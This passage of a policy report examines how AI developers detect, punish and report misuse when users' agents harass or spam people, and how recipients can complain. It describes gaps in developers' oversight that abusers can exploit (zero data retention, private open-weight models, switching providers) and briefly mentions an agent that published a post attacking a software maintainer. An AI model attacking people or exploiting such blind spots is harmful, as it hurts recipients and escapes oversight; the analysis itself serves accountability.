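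Binksmith's rule, which let the agents write only to people who had written to them first, is stricter and easier to check. It suits an experiment that doesn't need to contact anyone in particular. It would be too strict as a general rule for agents, because the driver couldn't ask a garage for a quote until the garage had written to him.

Asking the user wouldn't protect every recipient, because some users would approve anything. But a user who approved the contact would have chosen it, and the usage policies could apply to that choice as usual. Sage couldn't then say that the agents had thought of the emails by themselves. MJ Rathbun's operator could still tell his agent not to ask him, but he would find it harder to present what followed as the agent's decision.

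## How violations are detected, punished and reported

The tenant in Leeds still has his agent email his landlord every day, although she has told him to stop. Even if this counts as harassment under the AI developer's policy, his account will be unaffected unless the developer finds out about the emails, either itself or from a report, and decides to act.

### From detection to appeal

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors Claude partly with classifiers. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), these are versions of Claude that the company has instructed or trained to recognise particular violations, and several can check a conversation as it happens. If a classifier catches a threatening email while the agent is writing it, Anthropic may block the email before it reaches the recipient. Sanctions against the user come later and can only prevent further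 messages. A block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the policy.

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists similar automated tools and says staff may review what the tools flag. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), an OpenAI post about violence, adds that reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. In the tenant's case, a reviewer who did this would see forty emails instead of one.

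Google also combines automated systems with human review to look for misuse. Its examples include illegal activity, privacy violations, attempts to get around its safety measures, and "frauds, scams or other deceptive actions". Harassment and spam, which Google's policy bans, aren't among the examples, so users can't tell from the page whether Google looks for them.

The sanctions differ more than the methods of detection. Anthropic may warn a user, or throttle (slow down), limit, suspend or end their access. Throttling could delay the Texas company's 400 sales pitches, but the tenant, who needs only one email a day, might not notice it.

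OpenAI may warn users or restrict or close their accounts. It considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. When it bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It described these extra steps in its post about violence, so it may not take them for less serious violations, such as a tenant sending too many reminders.

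Google notifies users after confirming a violation. If they repeat it, Google may restrict their access to its AI products, their whole Google account, or both. If the tenant's agent writes from his Gmail address, losing the account would stop emails from that address, unlike a ban from Claude or ChatGPT. But he could also lose his photos and documents for pestering one person.

All three companies let users appeal penalties. Anthropic asks banned users to log in to the banned account and fill in a form, OpenAI accepts appeals by email or through its support service, and Google puts an appeal link in the notice of restriction. None of them describes an equivalent for someone an agent contacted, such as a landlord, whose complaint the company rejected.

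### What the developer can see

The tenant's chance of being caught depends on how he uses the model.

| Setting | What the developer can see | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own app | The instructions, the agent's messages and any replies the agent reads | Replies that arrive elsewhere |
| Its API, through another company's product | The requests that the product sends to the model | Who the user is, and whether the message went out |
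| A business customer with restricted data retention | Each request while the model processes it | Earlier requests, which it may not have kept |
| An open-weight model that the user runs privately | Nothing | Everything |

If the tenant connects his email account to ChatGPT or Claude, the developer has his instructions and the emails the agent sends. Once the agent opens the landlord's reply, "Stop writing to me," the developer has that too. It then has most of the information it needs to recognise the problem, but something must prompt it to look.

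When a company builds its own agent on a developer's model, the developer's customer is the company rather than the agent's users. OpenAI and Anthropic let such companies attach a user code to each request, so that the developer can tell users apart without knowing their names. Without these codes, the developer may mistake forty reminders from one user for single reminders from forty users.

According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds for violations across the customer's entire account. If one of the car-maintenance app's 10,000 users harasses a mechanic, his messages may be too small a share of the app's activity to trigger a warning. If Anthropic does send one, it goes to the app company, which has to work out which user is responsible. Anthropic could suspend the company instead, but the other 9,999 users would also lose their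 agent.

When customers use a model through a cloud provider, the model's developer may not see their prompts. In 2025, Amazon told Bedrock customers that it didn't share their prompts with the companies whose models they used, so those companies would depend on Amazon to notice violations.

Deleting customers' data protects their privacy but makes repeated messages harder to spot. In 2025, OpenAI normally kept API content for up to 30 days to check for abuse. If an agent sent a weekly reminder for three months, a reviewer at the end would find only the last four or five reminders.

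Some business customers had zero data retention, which meant OpenAI left their content out of these records. Anthropic offered something similar but could keep the results of its safety checks. Under such an arrangement, a classifier can still catch a single abusive email, but it could count forty polite ones only if the app included the earlier emails in each new request, as some apps do to give the model the context of what it has already written.

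The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can't see what a user does with it on his own computer. Meta's 2025 policy for Llama 4 listed an email address for reporting violations. Meta can end a violator's licence but can't disable his copy of the model.

OpenAI came across such private use in a case it published in February 2026. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement said that a campaign against critics of the government relied partly on locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned of their use because the user asked ChatGPT to polish reports on the campaign.

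### Why pestering is harder to detect than fraud

Fraud often leaves evidence in users' requests. In the same publication, OpenAI said it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer for running a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. The scammers asked ChatGPT for daily reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. A few users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

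A filter that judges one text at a time can miss harassment that consists of repeated messages. It would find little to flag in a tenant's fortieth email if that email contained an address, a sum of money and the word "please". OpenAI's EU report for 2024 listed harassment among the harms that one of the company's filters looked for in shared conversations and custom chatbots. But the public version of that filter defined harassment by the language of the text, and it had no category for spam.

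OpenAI says in its post about violence that "a single message may seem harmless on its own" even when the wider pattern is worrying. It has trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs that build up over long conversations. The same method might catch the tenant, but only if the conversation includes the landlord's refusal.

The landlord could refuse by phone, in person or through a friend, so the refusal may never reach the agent. The developer would then see a tenant patiently asking for £900 from someone who seemed not to have answered.

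Harmless reminders also far outnumber harassing ones, so even a fairly accurate detector could flag mostly innocent users. Suppose a million people have agents send reminders, and a thousand of those people are harassing someone. A detector that catches 90% of the harassers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 harassers and 9,990 innocent users. Fewer than one in twelve flagged users would have done anything wrong, so the developer would need people to review nearly 11,000 cases, many of them without knowing what the recipient wanted.

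A user who is caught can move to another account or developer. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help the user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

Developers sometimes warn each other about serious threats. Anthropic shares information about the operations it disrupts with authorities and other companies where it considers this appropriate. It is unlikely to do so for a tenant whose agent has sent forty emails asking for his deposit back, so if he switches to a different developer's agent, that developer probably won't know about the earlier emails.

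### Bans, cases and missing figures

According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. If the appeals and reversals all relate to these bans, users appealed about 3.5% of them, and roughly one appeal in ten succeeded.

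Anthropic doesn't say how many of these bans were for harassment or spam. It also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from a country where Claude isn't available, so the eightfold increase could come entirely from a crackdown on fake registrations.

The headline figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* cover child safety and government requests for data. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, but it gives no comparable total for harassment or spam. Google's page on enforcement contains no figures.

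None of these headline figures separates harassment or spam from other violations, or messages an agent sent from text its user only drafted. Someone contacted by an agent therefore can't learn from them whether the rules are ever enforced in cases like theirs.

The companies publish more detail under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. The European Commission's standard template for these reports has a category for online harassment, so the companies' spreadsheets may include a count. It would be difficult to interpret, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* makes clear:

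- OpenAI sorts complaints by the violation the complainant alleged, even if it later found a different one or none at all.
- It records a warning to a user as a suspension.
- If it takes two actions over one piece of content, it counts both.
- The services covered include ChatGPT and custom chatbots but not the API, so an agent that another company built on OpenAI's models wouldn't appear.

OpenAI may soon have to publish these reports more often. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which puts it under the Act's strictest rules. Such services must report at least every six months. The landlord still won't learn much from the reports unless OpenAI also counts complaints from people whom agents have contacted.

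Both companies also publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts them into hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Harassment and spam aren't separate categories, though a scam or an influence operation can involve either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical, so they aren't evidence of what ordinary users do.

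Anthropic has published a more detailed breakdown for hacking. It examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched what their users did to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It could do something similar for unwanted contact, for example by reporting how many banned users had kept contacting people who had asked them to stop.

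OpenAI's cases do include harassment. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement described efforts to silence dissidents, which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. One tactic was to report dissidents' social media accounts for invented violations. Li Ying, a dissident known on X as "Teacher Li", was among the people harassed.

He appears again in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A different group of users asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting him, and it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. OpenAI banned that group too. But it banned both groups for taking part in covert influence operations, so we can't infer from either case what it would do about a man who sends one polite email a day.

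### How a recipient can complain

The landlord first has to work out which company to complain to. She can see the tenant's address and perhaps his email provider, but not which model wrote the messages. Even a message that discloses it came from an AI may not name the model. Rob Pike knew which model had written his thank-you message because it was signed with the model's name. The operator of the agent that published a post attacking a Matplotlib maintainer never said which model had written it.

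Experts can sometimes identify the AI tool behind a call or message. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the security company Pindrop concluded that the caller had used ElevenLabs' voice-synthesis software. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs then suspended the user responsible. A landlord who receives forty emails from an agent about a deposit is unlikely to get expert help, and plain text contains far fewer clues than a recording.

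She could send the same complaint to several developers and let each search its records. OpenAI has matched text in its records with posts elsewhere. In one case, a user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. In principle, a developer could also trace an email to the conversation that produced it, if the landlord had copied the text word for word and the developer had kept the conversation. But none of the three developers offers recipients such a search.

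Anthropic's usage policy gives a "usersafety" email address for reporting outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful. Anybody can write to it without an account, and Anthropic doesn't specify what to include. Anthropic's *Reporting, Blocking, and Removing Content from Claude* describes a separate form, but it is for content in Claude conversations that users have shared.

On its general form, *Report content*, OpenAI asks for links to the content and, if the complainant thinks the content is illegal, a detailed explanation that names the law if possible. OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information. An email in the landlord's inbox has no link to submit, and few people could name the section of the Protection from Harassment Act that the tenant has broken.

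| Route | Intended for | What it asks for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's safety address | Outputs that may be inaccurate, biased or harmful | Nothing specific |
| OpenAI's report form | Content or activity that breaks the law or OpenAI's rules | Links, an explanation of any illegality, and a statement that the report is truthful |
| Google's form for automated calls | Problems with calls that Google makes to businesses | The help page doesn't say |

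OpenAI keeps reports confidential and says people who submit them should get an acknowledgement. If it acts on a report, it tells the owner of the content. The landlord may worry that the tenant will guess who complained, since the tenant has been writing to only one person about the deposit.

OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says that people can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in. This would help the landlord only if the tenant had published his conversation with the agent. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content* also seems to be written for users, because it tells people that by reporting content they allow Mistral to access "your input and output", neither of which the landlord has.

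EU law has the same gap. The Digital Services Act requires companies that host content to let anyone, with or without an account, report illegal material on their services. But the tenant's emails are in an inbox hosted by the landlord's email provider, so an AI developer could argue that it has nothing to take down.

People who use the right form may still not get an answer. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a September 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, got ChatGPT to produce harmful answers about suicide and eating disorders, and reported the 20 worst to OpenAI. Within two weeks, OpenAI had replied to one report, without saying which.

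The test covered only two conversations, and OpenAI may have improved since. In May 2026 the company said it aimed to review reports as quickly as possible and would tell people, "as appropriate", whether it had acted. But the researchers had an advantage over the landlord, because they could point to the exact answers in their own ChatGPT account.

A garage that complains about one of Google's automated calls is in a better position. Google made the call, so nobody has to identify the model or its operator. Google also records these calls, so it can check what the agent said. The garage can also opt out during the call without waiting for a decision.

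Elsewhere, the recipient has to supply most of the evidence. A useful complaint would include complete, dated copies of the messages and of the recipient's refusal. The developer may have no other record of the refusal, and without one it could easily mistake persistent contact for ordinary reminders.

### What email providers, carriers and WhatsApp can do

The landlord can report the emails as spam or block the tenant's address without knowing which model wrote them. Her email provider can act on her report alone, while a developer would first have to find the tenant's account.

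Email providers also limit what their own customers send. A personal Gmail account can normally send to no more than 500 recipients a day. The accountant's 400 job enquiries would fit within this limit, but the Texas company would exceed it by emailing 600 dentists in a day. Google's rules for bulk senders also restrict mail sent to Gmail inboxes from elsewhere, and Microsoft introduced requirements for high-volume senders to Outlook.com in May 2025.

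Such limits don't stop an agent from emailing one person once a day. A landlord can stop these emails by blocking her former tenant's address, at least until his agent opens another account. But filters also make mistakes, and if she blocks him, she may miss his formal notice that he is going to court.

Phone companies judge callers mainly by the pattern of calls from their numbers. Since 2019, the FCC has allowed American carriers to block calls by default if reasonable analysis suggests that they are unwanted. Carriers also label suspicious calls, for example as "Spam Risk". These systems can catch a number that makes thousands of short calls, but they would not flag calls from 200 drivers' agents that each rang a garage once from a different phone.

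Regulators can penalize carriers as well as callers. The industry traced the fake Biden calls to Lingo Telecom, which agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify the caller properly. The FCC also fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. ElevenLabs could take away its user's account, but only a regulator could impose these penalties.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has rules that fit persistent contact better than any AI developer's. A business may message people first only if they have given it their number and agreed to hear from it. It must also respect requests to stop, whether made on WhatsApp or elsewhere. If a customer tells a garage by phone that she wants no more messages, the garage's agent may not send her another on WhatsApp.

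WhatsApp also makes it easy to provide evidence. When someone reports a sender, WhatsApp receives that sender's last five messages to them, so the recipient doesn't have to copy anything or name a law. Reports and blocks can lower a business's quality rating. In 2025, a new business could start conversations with only 250 people in 24 hours and needed a good record to reach more.

From 15 January 2026, a separate Meta rule barred companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI assistant from WhatsApp's platform for businesses. ChatGPT had to leave, but other businesses, such as garages, could still use AI to answer their customers. The assistants that left had mostly replied to people who wrote to them, so removing them spared few people an unwanted message. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in Italy while it investigated whether the rule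 unfairly favoured Meta's own assistant.

The campaign against Takaichi allows a rough comparison between developers and the services that carry messages. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, but it went ahead anyway. According to the user's own progress report, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days. The posts that OpenAI could find attracted almost no attention.

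The platforms could act because the fake accounts were on their own services. They would have more trouble with an agent that uses several services to reach one person. If a landlord blocks a tenant's email address, the tenant's agent can text her, and if she blocks his number, it can message her on a social network. Only the landlord would see that he kept contacting her after she blocked him, because each company would see just a first message on its own service.
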